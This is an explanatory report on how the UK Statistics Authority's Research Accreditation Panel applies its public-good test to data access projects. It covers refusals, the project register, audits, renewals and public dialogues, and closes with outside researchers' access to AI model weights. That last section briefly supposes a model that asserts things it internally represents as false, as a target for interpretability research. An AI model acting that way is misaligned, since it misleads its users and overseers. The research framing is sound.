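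If the Panel told the minimum-wage economists that their study would not provide useful evidence for policy, they could not ask the appeal panel to reassess the application. They would do better to revise it, name the decisions that their findings could inform and apply again. They might have grounds for an appeal if the Panel had refused the study for a reason outside the Criteria, such as that another team was already working on the subject or that the findings could embarrass a minister.

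This limited right covers only the Panel's processes. It does not help an applicant whose data owner refuses, and it probably does not help one whose form the support staff keep returning with more questions, because there is no Panel decision to appeal against. An applicant could presumably ask a court to review whether the Authority had acted lawfully, but that would be a slow and expensive way to argue about the value of a study.

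### How long researchers wait

The average of eight working days in 2021 is the clearest published measure of speed, but it covers only the accreditation decision. Data owners then had to approve projects before the Panel considered them, so the average presumably excludes the wait for their approval. It also comes from the first months of a new system.

In June 2022 the Panel asked the Authority and the processors for figures on every step towards access, with a clear start and end for each, so that it could find the bottlenecks. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 31 March 2025* (2025) shows that the Panel was still asking for standard figures on how long environments take to deliver their services. In December 2025 members received performance figures for the whole year, but the published minutes do not include them.

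According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), the chair told members that a report by the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, had highlighted researchers' concerns about the "data pipeline", the steps that bring data to them. The chair added that the Authority assesses environments for security and capability without regularly asking researchers about their experience. Members agreed to consider adding researchers' feedback to the accreditation of environments.

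Some delays have little to do with the public good. Several SRS projects fell behind in 2025 over the risk that somebody could identify people in the data. According to the UK Statistics Authority's June 2025 minutes, the Panel discussed what the Act means by "reasonably likely" identification and whether the environments' precautions were proportionate. ONS warns that complex projects, approvals from data owners and busy periods can lengthen the wait.

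ONS has also replaced the SRS's application system. *The Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service (PASS)* reported that approval times had improved significantly, and attributed this to a more efficient process, a more detailed form and fewer applications. At that point the Authority had approved only two projects through the new system and one was live, so the improvement had not yet been tested under a normal workload.

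### One form for every environment

Researchers can also lose time answering almost the same questions twice. Research Data Scotland's *RDS strengthens public involvement for research access* notes that application questions may differ just enough between UK nations that applicants have to rewrite their answers.

In 2025 the UK Statistics Authority and Administrative Data Research UK, a partnership that supports research with public records, developed a standard form that any secure environment could use. The Panel reviewed it in September, before it was piloted. Members wanted to limit the number of attachments and check that the word limits did not encourage padding. According to the Authority's minutes, they also suggested asking for less detail about outside data that consisted only of totals or averages, since these carry less risk than records on individuals. The pilot was under way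 by December and due to end in March 2026.

At the December meeting, the SRS also proposed to stop offering exploratory projects, which few researchers wanted. Panel members agreed that the existing arrangement was inefficient, but they were unsure whether ending it would leave some researchers with no way to find out if their study was possible. They suggested that SRS staff could instead give applicants quick tables of record counts for a dataset. The economists could then check whether enough low-paying firms appeared in the data before spending weeks on a full application.

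## Which projects were accepted, amended or refused

By July 2020, the Panel had accredited nearly 100 projects in almost a year and had not rejected any application outright. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020) for that month attribute the lack of rejections to the "comprehensive user support" that researchers get while preparing their applications. Later records contain many more acceptances and a few disputes, but no clear refusal.

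### Looking for a refusal

The Panel accredited nearly 100 projects without refusing any. If it had been refusing 3% of applications, the chance of this would have been only about one in 20. An application that reached the Panel in its first year was therefore very likely to succeed eventually.

The Panel accredited about four in five projects at the first attempt in its May and July 2020 meetings. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020) show that it accredited sixteen of twenty new projects in May and seven of nine in July. The minutes list the 23 successful projects but do not name the other six or explain what was wrong with them. Since the Panel had never completely rejected an application, it probably sent most or all of the six back for changes.

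The Panel could also accept a project on condition that the researchers made small changes. Officials could approve these changes themselves, so the researchers didn't have to wait for another meeting. In July 2020 the Panel conditionally accepted a study by the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a government body set up during the pandemic, on how to identify local flare-ups of COVID-19.

The UK Statistics Authority's minutes for the Panel's five meetings in 2025 record no refusals, and neither do those for December 2021, March 2022, late 2023, June 2024 or September 2024. This is limited evidence that there were none, because the Panel moved its reviews online in December 2020 and has since decided most referred cases between meetings. Its minutes are mainly about policy, processors and a few difficult projects. Members receive a separate report on routine accreditation work, and a refusal could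 appear there but not in the minutes.

The Panel also reviews few projects now. In late 2023 the UK Statistics Authority told members that use of the Project Accreditation Tool, the checklist for routine cases, had risen from 63% to 89% of projects. The system has accredited nearly 1,300 projects since October 2019, or about 190 a year. If 11% still go to the Panel, it decides roughly 20 a year.

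Those 20 should include the hardest cases. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2021) for December describes a model in which only the "most risky projects" receive the Panel's independent scrutiny. If the Panel has refused none of these either, that would be stronger evidence of a generous system than routine approvals are.

### The promised summaries

According to the UK Statistics Authority's June 2026 terms of reference, "summary information on applications rejected by the RAP" (the Panel), with the reasons, "will be published". No such summary seems to be public, so outsiders still have to search the minutes for refusals. The Panel's page has no summary, and the page with the public registers lists only accredited projects and researchers.

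Either the Panel has never refused a project, or it has and the Authority has not published the summary it promised. The first seems more likely given the Panel's early record, but outsiders cannot be sure. The Authority could settle the question with one sentence in an annual report, but the terms do not require it to announce that a year has passed without refusals.

Even a complete set of summaries would cover only applications that the Panel itself rejected, and none of those that ended earlier.

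### What could happen to 100 enquiries

Suppose three secure environments each receive 100 enquiries from researchers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Strict environment | Lenient environment | Slow environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher gives up because staff doubt the public benefit | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher gives up because of delay, cost or missing data | 5 | 10 | 50 |
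| Data owner declines | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Researcher submits an application | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Application refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Application accredited | 40 | 90 | 40 |

All three environments have a refusal rate of zero. In the strict one, almost half the enquiries fail the public-good test, but this happens in emails and phone calls before anyone submits a form. No enquiries fail it in the lenient one. A public register would show 40 accredited projects for the strict environment and 90 for the lenient one, and a reader might conclude that the lenient one was more popular.

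Counting the enquiries would distinguish the lenient environment from the other two, but not the strict one from the slow one, because 60 researchers drop out of each. To tell those two apart, staff would have to record why each researcher left. They would also have to record data owners' refusals separately from their own doubts about the public benefit, since an owner may refuse a good project because the owner has no staff to prepare the data.

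Another set of figures would show how much applications change. Suppose that staff in the lenient environment sent back 60 of the 90 forms before submission. The test improved the projects if researchers replaced a commercial question with one that mattered to policy, but it improved only the write-up if they just added a paragraph about ministers. Comparing the first and last drafts of a sample of applications would show which of these happened.

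Figures of this kind would leave out researchers who read the Criteria, decided they had no chance and never got in touch, though a survey might find some of them.

In July 2020 the Panel asked for information on applications that ended before reaching it, because it had not rejected any itself. The Authority was to work with the secure environments to record the numbers for a future report. In late 2023 the Panel still noticed a general lack of management information when it reviewed the environments. Two years later the Authority presented its annual figures, and members asked it to include every accredited processor in future, according to the UK Statistics Authority's December 2025 minutes. The number of abandoned applications still does not appear to be public.

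The British system is probably somewhere between the lenient and slow examples. The listed purposes are broad enough to cover most competent social science, so staff probably don't turn away many researchers for lack of public benefit. They do question applicants about it, though, and researchers have complained about delays. This is a guess based on the rules and a few descriptions of the process. Anyone who wanted to copy the test would need the missing figures to know how often it changes or stops a project.

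### Programmes with broad aims

The Panel's most visible disagreements have been about the scope of projects. Programmes are the hardest to assess, because some of their research questions may not have been decided when the Panel makes its decision.

The Research Accreditation Panel decided against very broad or "mission-based" programmes in September 2024, but the UK Statistics Authority's minutes show that members supported accrediting programmes in general and knew of examples that had already passed. They chose to work out the limits case by case. Officials brought a test case that December, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 4 December 2024* (2024).

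In May 2025 the chair called a special meeting at short notice to consider two more applications. One was for a programme on health, work, prevention and inequalities, led by NHS England, which runs the health service in England. The programme's title, which also mentioned "Health & Growth Accelerators", sounds at least as broad as anything the Panel had warned about, but members accredited it in full. The UK Statistics Authority's minutes record that members asked about the programme's methods, but not what the answers were or why the programme was acceptable. The application may have contained very specific questions, but without seeing it or a short statement of reasons, the next applicant cannot tell how broad a programme can be.

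The other application, "Analysis to Incentivize Business Growth", reached the Panel before HMRC had agreed to share its data. Officials from the Department for Business and Trade and ONS wanted to use Real Time Information, the payroll records that employers send to HMRC. Members asked about the data, the method and how the researchers would deal with bias. They also thought the application should have explained its links to an earlier "starting point" project with the same lead researcher.

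The Panel was worried about breadth, and one of its criticisms was that the application would have been stronger with more research questions. These concerns are consistent because a goal as wide as encouraging business growth could cover almost any study of firms. Adding specific questions, such as whether a particular tax relief led small firms to hire more people, would lengthen the application but make the project easier to judge.

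The Panel gave the project exploratory status for the time being rather than refusing the application, and agreed to hold another special meeting once HMRC had given its approval. Members also decided to require more information from future applicants, because projects this broad would be hard to accredit without it.

This compromise was sensible but not very informative. The researchers could start work, HMRC could still refuse without going against a full accreditation, and the Panel avoided a final judgement on the public good of the full study. The public would benefit only if a full, publishable project followed. The minutes of the next three quarterly meetings do not mention the project again or show that the second special meeting took place. The Panel may have dealt with the project by correspondence, or HMRC may not have agreed.

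Members from ONS, NHS England and HMRC attended the May meeting, and all three organisations had an interest in at least one of the applications. The minutes do not record whether anyone declared an interest or stepped aside.

### A middle option that may disappear

Exploratory accreditation gave the Panel an option besides accepting or refusing a project. The SRS's December 2025 proposal would remove that option in the ONS environment.

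The proposal went against an earlier suggestion to make more room for exploratory work, which the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2022) records for March. The change was meant to help researchers who could not finish an application without knowing how good the data were. Panel members agreed with the suggestion, which came from a discussion of bias in research. Someone who has to describe a full analysis before seeing any data may find that the plan does not work, and then change it in ways that happen to produce a more interesting result. A short exploratory stage lets the researcher find the problem first and then write a realistic plan.

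In December 2025 members discussed other ways to achieve the same thing. A full project could start with a feasibility check. Researchers could also practise on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the structure of real ones. Either might suit an economist who only needs to know whether a survey includes enough low-paying firms. Synthetic data would be less useful to someone worried about errors in the real records, because they might not reproduce those errors.

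The Panel made no final decision, but asked the SRS to look into providing simple summary tables and to discuss the future of exploratory projects with the chair. Low demand is a good reason to end a service that takes up staff time. But the growth project had used exploratory status as provisional approval while HMRC decided, and summary tables could not provide that.

### What the register reveals

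Most accredited projects never appear in the Panel's minutes. The main public source for these is the register, which the UK Statistics Authority publishes as a spreadsheet. The version on its page in late 2026 was correct to 1 June. Each entry is a single line of basic facts, such as the title, the researchers and the protected data.

An earlier version from the UK Statistics Authority (2025), correct to 16 April that year, also names each researcher's organisation. Its first entries are a good cross-section of the system's users.

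| Organisation | Project | Protected data from ONS |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, a consultancy | TechNation programme evaluation | Register of businesses |
| Ipsos MORI, a research company | Evaluation of the Energy Entrepreneurs Fund | Business and earnings surveys, register of businesses |
| St Mungo's, a homelessness charity | Research on homeless mortality among St Mungo's clients | Death registrations |
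| Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a professional body | The changing nature of the HR and training practitioner profession | Population survey |
| University College London | Housing, family and environmental risk factors for hospital admissions in children | Death registrations, 2011 census sample |
| Bank of England | Homeownership of the young | Household spending survey, register of businesses, retail prices |

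The Criteria do not ban companies, and commercial researchers often work on accredited projects. Nine of the first 46 projects on the list, accredited between October 2019 and April 2020, included somebody from a consultancy or research company. Several of the nine evaluated public schemes or policies, which easily fits the listed purposes.

Other projects are harder to judge from their titles. The consultancy Hardisty Jones Associates received accreditation for "Medina Valley Marine Sector Proposition and Funding". The title suggests a case for investment in a local industry, perhaps for a public body trying to create jobs. That could well serve the public good, but the entry does not record who wanted the work or what decision it would support. The professional body in the table was studying its own profession, and readers cannot see how it explained the wider benefit.

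The early entries may also make access look simpler than it is. Of those 46 projects, 42 used at least some data from ONS, the Authority's own executive office. In July 2020 the Authority told the Panel that most data shared under the Act still came from ONS. These projects therefore provide little evidence of how often researchers can persuade other departments to share.

The list also includes the minimum-wage project, for which three researchers from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research received accreditation on 20 April 2020. They were to work in the SRS with two surveys of people and a register of businesses. Judging by their names, none of these sources is mainly about the technology that firms buy. The researchers may have brought in other data or inferred the use of technology from the kinds of job in each industry. The list includes only protected data, so it does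 not show which they did.

### What the register leaves out

The register's biggest omission is information about the public good. It includes neither the purposes that applicants tick nor their explanation of the expected benefit. The April 2025 version did not even have a column for the abstract that applicants write for the register, and the Authority does not mention abstracts when it describes what the current version contains. Publishing the abstracts and chosen purposes would take little effort and would let readers see how the Authority applies its test.

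The register does not list sponsors either, although the application form includes a question about them. It shows that Frontier Economics evaluated a programme, but not who paid for the evaluation.

The entries record no refusals, conditions or reasons for decisions. They do not show which projects the Panel considered and which passed through the tool, so readers cannot compare the two groups. Nor do they show which projects began as re-submissions, though some of the dates offer a hint. Project 2019/025, on concessionary fares in Northern Ireland, received accreditation in February 2020, six weeks after 2019/026. If the Authority numbers applications as they arrive, the earlier one took longer, perhaps because of a revision, a data owner or an ordinary delay.

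The register also doesn't show how its entries have changed. Project 2020/003, on housing and employment, was accredited on 17 January 2020, yet its data include the Business Impact of COVID-19 Survey, which did not exist then. The researchers must have received permission to add it later. Because the register shows the current list of data next to the original date, a reader could easily assume that the Authority approved everything at once. Publishing the dates and reasons for additions would show how far projects move from their original plans.

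The total of nearly 1,300 projects probably includes 105 older ones, about 8%, that the Authority moved to accreditation under the Act in 2023. An ONS body called the Microdata Release Panel had already approved these projects, so they are poor evidence of what happens to new applicants.

Finally, the register does not link to results, so anyone checking whether researchers have published their findings would need to search for each project by name. The Authority's list of fields does not include whether a project is exploratory, and so exempt from publishing. In July 2020 the Panel supported publishing case studies of completed projects, and the Authority agreed to find out from the secure environments when results appeared.

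Case studies can show that the system is capable of producing public benefits. In December 2021, two scientists told the Panel how their accredited COVID-19 research had informed policy during the pandemic, including through reports to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advised ministers. Members called it "a fantastic example" of research in the public good, and it probably was. But the Authority and the Panel naturally choose good examples, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of projects delivered the benefits their applications promised. A link to results for every project would make that share much easier to estimate.

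The register is more useful for looking up researchers. In March 2022 members backed a proposal to make it searchable by researcher's name, so that anyone could see which data a person had used. This would help others repeat a study or spot a researcher who had tried the same idea on several datasets. The Panel would also not have to look for personal bias itself. Users can now search the spreadsheet by name, though only for the details it records.

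### Checks while a project is running

Accreditation relies on what researchers say they will do. Suppose that halfway through the minimum-wage study, the maker of self-service tills offers the economists more money and asks for a breakdown of the shops most likely to automate. The application would still describe a policy study, so the Authority would need a way to notice the change.

The first opportunity is output checking, which the Authority said in December 2021 protects privacy and ensures that results match the project's accredited aims. The economists cannot take the breakdown away until staff release it. Staff can therefore stop results that clearly have nothing to do with the project, but they would struggle to detect a new motive behind relevant ones. A table of investment by type of shop might look like a normal part of the policy study.

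In March 2025 the Panel asked to hear about a project on the semi-automated checking of research outputs. Software can help to find a table cell that describes only two firms, but it is unlikely to settle whether the table serves the purpose in the application, because someone has to read both.

The Authority proposed a second check, an audit of live projects, in the same month as it proposed a shorter application form with more tick-box answers. It saw the audit as one of the safeguards that would make greater automation acceptable. Under the March 2022 plan, auditors would look at every area of the Criteria. They would choose some projects by risk, which focuses their limited time on those that already look worrying, and others at random, which can help them find problems nobody suspected and estimate how common those problems are.

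Panel members wanted the audits to start with a small sample that would grow over time. They also suggested asking researchers fewer open-ended questions and making sure the secure environments had enough staff to help. At the same meeting, the Authority said it lacked the resources for further reviews of processors' capability for now and would check only their security.

The audits would be the best evidence of whether projects stay within their stated purpose. If the Authority checked 50 random projects and found that two had gone beyond theirs, readers could roughly estimate the rate across the whole system. The 2025 minutes include no audit results and no information on whether the programme of checks is running as planned.

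In September 2025 the Panel supported a new procedure, starting that December, for processors to report major incidents and significant changes on standard forms. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes, members asked about deadlines, but the official in charge preferred to let processors report as soon as was practical. Members also suggested extending the duty to researchers, which the Authority agreed to consider. Such reporting might help with a lost password or a data leak, but it would be less likely to expose the till-maker's offer unless the forms covered changes of sponsor or purpose.

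### Renewal after five years

Project accreditation lasts five years. The first projects under the Act began in October 2019, so the UK Statistics Authority needed a renewal policy by October 2024. Its *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) record that the Panel agreed to one that summer.

Researchers who need more time fill in a shorter form and justify the extension. Officials check that the project has not changed since accreditation, apart from changes they have already approved, and that every data owner's permission is up to date. If they find significant changes or "scope creep" (gradual expansion beyond the original plan), the researchers must submit a full new application. An extension can last up to three years, with exceptions decided case by case.

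This is the only time somebody compares every continuing project with its original application. The economists who accepted the till-maker's money would have to describe their work again, and could get into trouble if it no longer matched their application. But projects that finish within five years never reach this stage, and most studies of a single policy should take less time than that.

The renewal rules also focus on whether the project has stayed the same. The Panel did not discuss whether the research had informed a decision, reached the public or produced useful findings. The request for a justification might prompt applicants to report this, but an official could approve five more papers on minimum wages without asking what had happened to the first five. Applicants have to predict the benefits of their research at the start, so it would make sense to ask at renewal how those predictions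 turned out.

The 2026 draft of the Criteria keeps the five-year maximum and requires renewal for continued access. It does not mention the three-year limit on extensions, so that would presumably remain a matter of policy.

### Withdrawing accreditation

The Authority can also stop a project early. The draft in the *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation lists the following grounds for suspension or withdrawal:

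- The project no longer complies with the code of practice.
- It has lost its ethical approval.
- It is no longer in the public interest.
- A data breach has occurred in connection with it.
- A court has ordered the research to stop.
- None of its researchers is still accredited.

The public-interest ground would cover the till-maker's takeover of the minimum-wage study if the study's primary purpose had become selling tills. It could also apply to a project that no longer served a purpose, for example because better data had become available, though the Authority would surely be reluctant to halt honest research for that reason.

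The wording works less well for an applicant who lied from the beginning, because a project that was never in the public interest cannot be "no longer" in it. Under the draft's section on researchers, a researcher can lose accreditation for completing an application dishonestly or withholding important information. If every researcher on the project lost accreditation, the project could lose its own as well. The Authority could probably reach the right result this way, but listing a false application as a ground for withdrawing a project's accreditation would be simpler.

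The Panel makes the final decision on new applications that staff refer to it. When a project may lose accreditation, however, the Panel receives a report and only advises the Authority, which decides. The researchers can appeal, and under the draft they may also submit a new application.

The 2025 minutes do not record the withdrawal of any research project. There may have been no reason to withdraw one, or the Authority may have dealt with problems informally by asking researchers to return to their original plan. Support staff can still cite the power to withdraw a project when they make such a request. The Authority could also state in its annual report how often they need to do so.

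## Whether people agree on what the public good means

Few applications fail the public-good test, so the Panel's decisions reveal little about how people understand it. Applicants' written answers and the public's stated views are more informative. Applicants mostly describe the public good as evidence for policy. Members of the public accept that, but they also want somebody to consider who might be harmed and who is left out.

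### What applicants write

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Defining the Public Good in Applications to Access Public Data* (2021) is a content analysis of 30 applications. Twelve came from the 90 made to the Panel between October 2019 and July 2020. The other 18 came from 50 made to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee (the ethics committee) since 2016. The researchers sorted all 140 by topic and type of applicant, then picked the 30 at random within those groups as far as they could. In the Panel sample, six applications were from academics, two from government and four from companies or charities.

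The Panel's form has a separate box for each kind of benefit, so the researchers counted which ones applicants had filled in. The ethics committee's form has a single large box, so a coder read each answer and decided which of the same seven benefits it mentioned. A second coder repeated this for four of the 18.

| Benefit | Panel applications (of 12) | Ethics committee applications (of 18) | Applications where both coders agreed (of 4) |
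|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for policy decisions | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Evidence for decisions that benefit society | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for public services | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Replicating or challenging existing research | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Extending understanding | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Replicating or challenging official statistics | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Improving existing statistics | 1 | 15 | 3 |

All 12 Panel applicants said they would provide evidence for policy. The sample is small, but if only three-quarters of applicants made this claim, the chance of finding it in all 12 would be about 3%. The low figures are much less certain, since one in 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere between under 1% and almost 40%.

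Applicants need only one kind of benefit to pass, so a blank box doesn't mean the applicant rejects that kind. The average Panel applicant filled in about three boxes.

Only one of the 12 offered to check or challenge official statistics, probably because most outside researchers want to use the data to study something else, such as wages. The Office for Statistics Regulation suggested another reason, that applicants may be reluctant to say they will dispute the figures they are asking to use. This is plausible, but the Panel forms don't support it very well. Offers to improve existing statistics were just as rare, and nobody should be nervous about making those.

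The gap between applications that mention improving statistics and those that mention challenging them is much wider in the ethics committee sample, at 15 to 4. But half the applications in that sample came from government, and all nine of those mentioned improving statistics. A government department is unlikely to describe revising its own figures as challenging them.

A rival explanation is that applicants write whatever they expect to succeed. The regulator raised this possibility too, noting that applicants might think a link to policy improves their chances of approval. Academics have another reason to mention policy, because the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, rewards influence outside universities. Support staff may also have asked applicants to say more about policy before submitting the form.

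This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for both the many claims about policy and the few challenges to official statistics. If it is right, the forms mainly show what applicants think the assessors want. The regulator recommended interviewing researchers to find out more. Reading the papers from these projects would also help. If researchers who never mentioned official statistics on the form later criticised them in those papers, they may well have been holding back when they applied.

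Some applicants described benefits that have no separate box on the form. Fourteen of the 30 mentioned saving public money or spending it better, and six mentioned better information about particular regions. Others said that linking datasets or working with other organisations was valuable in itself. Most of these benefits would probably fit under one of the official headings, but researchers' idea of the public good seems a little wider than the form's categories.

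### How far two readers agreed

The two coders judged four applications against seven benefits and agreed on 21 of the 28 judgements, or 75%. They agreed on all eight judgements about policy decisions and public services, but on only 13 of the 20 about the other five benefits.

The Office for Statistics Regulation called 75% "substantial" agreement, citing a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. But that scale is for kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, and 75% is raw agreement. The correction matters because two people who answered every question by tossing a coin would still agree about half the time. Kappa is calculated as follows:

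kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder found a benefit in half the cases, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.5. Landis and Koch called that "moderate", and their "substantial" band starts at 0.61. If each coder found a benefit in 80% of the cases, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only about 0.22.

The published table shows where the coders agreed but not what they answered, so readers can calculate only an upper limit for kappa. With 21 matches out of 28, the most favourable pattern of answers gives a kappa of about 0.53, so overall agreement was moderate at best.

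This weakens the ethics committee figures and any comparison with them. It doesn't affect the Panel figures, because counting filled boxes takes little judgement. But none of the four double-coded applications had gone to the Panel, so the check provides no direct evidence of how consistently assessors read Panel applications.

Two readers using the official list disagreed about benefit to society in two of four cases, which is still a little worrying. But assessors could disagree about several boxes and still both approve a project. The Authority could find out how often they disagree about the decision itself by comparing Panel members' first written replies to the same application, which would be a far better test than having two coders read four forms.

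### What 68 members of the public thought

Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK) and the Office for Statistics Regulation commissioned a public dialogue in 2022 on what the public good means. Sixty-eight people attended one-day workshops in London, Cardiff, Glasgow, Belfast or online (Harkness, Rijneveld and colleagues, 2022, *Public perceptions of public good*). Local recruiters found most of them through community groups, posters and social media, and left out anyone who worked with or studied data. Participants first discussed their own ideas of the public good. They then heard short presentations from the two organisations and talked through hypothetical cases. Ten of them returned for an online session a month later.

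Kashef and Cowan (2024), in *Exploring UK-wide public perceptions of the 'public good' use of data*, summarise the 24 hours of discussion in five findings:

- The public should have a say in whether a use of data serves the public good.
- Research should meet real needs, including those of small groups and future generations.
- Organisations should explain clearly how they use data and what comes of it.
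- Research should minimise harm.
- Safeguards such as the Five Safes should apply everywhere, which would help people feel confident about sharing more data.

The 68 participants were not a representative sample, and the organisers did not intend them to be. Only one gave an age over 64. The sponsors, who want researchers to use more data, also supplied the explanations that participants relied on. Their representatives stayed throughout the London workshop, but left the others after their presentations so that participants could criticise them freely. The dialogue is good evidence of the arguments people make once they understand the system, but not of how many people in Britain would make them.

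Participants agreed with much of the Criteria. They were happy for research to inform policy and services, and those at the follow-up session also accepted research that only adds to knowledge or checks existing evidence. Applicants seldom claim either of these last two benefits on the Panel's form, so they may be more cautious than the public would require.

The wording of the test caused more trouble. The Authority treats "public interest" and "public good" as the same thing, but many participants took the first to mean something the public finds interesting and the second to mean something wholly good. Taken literally, "wholly good" would be a far stricter test, because most useful research is bad for someone.

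Participants also wanted members of the public to help judge individual projects. Some thought that elected politicians already did this on their behalf, while others strongly distrusted politicians. One participant would have preferred "someone working in a coffee shop". The Panel's independent members are supposed to be senior researchers, which leaves no place for ordinary members of the public.

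Participants went furthest beyond the Criteria on harm. They wanted somebody to anticipate it before researchers get the data, and seemed to worry more about stereotyping than about leaks. One participant knew young people who had started carrying knives after reading that more people were carrying them. Accurate, anonymous and properly published statistics could have this effect, so removing names and checking outputs for privacy would not prevent it.

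According to Harkness and colleagues, participants also felt that nobody should release data for research that could widen inequality. This standard would be hard to apply to a study of minimum wages, because nobody knows beforehand whether the study will help the low-paid or their employers. It would be easier to apply to a project with a planned use, such as a tool for deciding which areas get a service.

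Participants disagreed on some questions. In the first workshops, some thought research should help as many people as possible and others thought it should help those in greatest need. The ten who came back settled on need. The published summary presents this as the participants' clear view, but the first round doesn't justify so strong a claim. Participants also disagreed about whether benefits to people abroad should count. Some welcomed private companies as efficient, while others firmly opposed them, expecting companies to put profit before truth.

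### A definition that includes risk

The National Data Guardian's official guidance, *What do we mean by public benefit?* (2022), does weigh benefit against risk. It defines public benefit as a "net good", meaning a good "not outweighed by any associated risk". The Guardian advises on the use of health and adult social care data in England, and the guidance is for organisations that want to use such data without a person's consent for purposes other than that person's own care. It draws on a separate dialogue with more than 100 people in 2021.

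An organisation first asks whether the project would benefit the public or a section of it. It then considers how large and how likely each risk is, and whether the risk can be avoided or reduced. If some risk remains, the organisation should look for a safer way to do the work, reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and decide whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. Under the Act's public-interest condition, an assessor needs to answer only the first question.

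The National Data Guardian also says that a project fails if its only benefit is a company's profit, but that proportionate profit is acceptable if the public gains too. In one example, a company wants to test a treatment-planning tool on the records of 15 million hospital inpatients and later sell the tool to the NHS. Nobody can be sure the tool will work, so the data provider asks the company to show that its profit would be proportionate, reviews the benefits at set points, and ends access if it becomes clear that there won't be any.

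The guidance is more cautious partly because it covers data that could identify patients. The Guardian thinks the privacy risks of anonymous data are unlikely to outweigh a public benefit, which helps to explain why the Act's test can work without weighing benefits against risks. But the Guardian's list of risks also includes worse inequality and the manipulation of findings for purposes against the public interest, and anonymising data does not reduce either risk.

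The guidance has no scale for comparing benefits with risks, so two committees could follow every step and still disagree, though they would both be answering the same question.

### What happened after the dialogue

The statistics regulator's researchers continued to study what the phrase meant. In *Statistics that serve the public good*, Nickson and Cowan (2023) described their work towards a definition for official statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation then published a "think piece", *How statistics can serve the public good* (2024). In *Exploring public perceptions of the public good use of data*, Kashef, Nickson and Cowan argued that the public should be involved in deciding what the public good means. Kashef (2025), in *Walking the walk*, described how ADR UK was acting on the dialogue in its public engagement work.

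So far this has had little effect on the test. In June 2025 the UK Statistics Authority planned to begin its review of the Criteria with an informal exercise to understand the public's views. Panel members asked for the formal consultation to be as open as possible, and for active public engagement if the Authority wanted major changes. The Authority says it then held a focus group for researchers in November and planned one for other stakeholders in January 2026. The *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation page lists its audiences as academics, analysts, economists, government, local government, researchers and statisticians, though other people could presumably respond.

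The *Digital Economy Act 2017* draft keeps the same purposes, but its stricter ethics condition moves closer to the participants' views on harm. It would also require processors to assess whether their work is "consistent with public expectations", but it doesn't explain how they should find out what the public expects. The dialogue would not help them much with companies or inequality, because people expected different things on those subjects.

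### Too loose, or too close to policy?

medConfidential (2020), a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, thinks that government departments use the Act's research powers to serve themselves. It describes some of the work as "policy-based evidence-making", in which a department defines and funds a project and the contractor has no freedom to produce research findings. The group wanted ADR UK to publish the substantive details of every project and all its outputs, and to limit how much it pays towards departments' own staff.

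Its main targets were the departments and ADR UK's funding, but the criticism also applies to the wording of the Criteria. A department that wants to know whether its policy works and one that wants figures to defend its policy can both say they are providing evidence for policy.

The duty to publish is part of the reply, since other researchers can then seek accreditation to check the results. But the department may own the data and refuse to share it with its critics.

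medConfidential (2025) raised a related problem in evidence to Ofcom, the communications regulator, on researchers' access to information from online services. It asked whether a project's funding, its question or the nationality of those involved should count against it, and predicted that "everything will get gamed". This is probably true of any published criteria. Secret criteria would be worse, because honest applicants could not prepare for them and nobody could check how officials applied them. It makes more sense to limit what an applicant can gain by gaming the test, through compulsory publication and audits.

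The test is also arguably too closely tied to policy. Three of the six purposes concern evidence for decisions, and these account for 27 of the 35 boxes that the 12 Panel applicants filled in. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought that extending understanding was probably the most direct way for research to benefit the public, yet only three of the 12 applicants claimed that purpose. A researcher who wants to know why wages fell in the 1990s may feel obliged to invent a policy use for the answer.

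The Criteria do not require this, because extending understanding of an economic trend is enough. The pressure seems to come from applicants' expectations and perhaps from questions from support staff. The Authority could reduce it without changing the Criteria, for example by publishing a successful application that makes no claim about policy.

Defenders of a broad test can also point out that nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful. From the start, the UK Statistics Authority had in mind benefits as varied as social cohesion, innovation and economic growth. Participants in both public dialogues accepted benefits that were indirect or slow to appear, and the National Data Guardian considers the idea of the public good too complex for a single formula. A narrower list of benefits would make decisions clearer but exclude some good research.

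The test's breadth also hides disagreement. If two assessors each approved 97% of applications at random, they would agree 94% of the time without sharing any idea of the public good. Regular agreement among Panel members is therefore weak evidence that they understand the test the same way. Their differences would matter much more if the Panel had to refuse a substantial share of projects. It would then have to decide how much harm, inequality or private profit is too much, and the Criteria give very little guidance on this.

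## How outside researchers get access to AI model weights today

Developers of private AI models already decide case by case which outsiders may examine the models and how closely. They do not appear to have published a test like the one in the Criteria. This matters little for much safety research, which anyone with an account can do.

### Projects that need more than a chat window

A researcher who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice can ask it a thousand questions and count the bad answers. This requires only a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the questions automatically. Other projects require access to the weights themselves, or to the calculations the model makes with them.

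Interpretability is the clearest case. To answer a question, a model calculates a huge number of intermediate values, called activations. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model sometimes asserts things it internally represents as false. They could record the activations for many true and false statements, look for a pattern that separates the two, then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see whether the answers change. They couldn't do this through a chat window, which shows only the answers.

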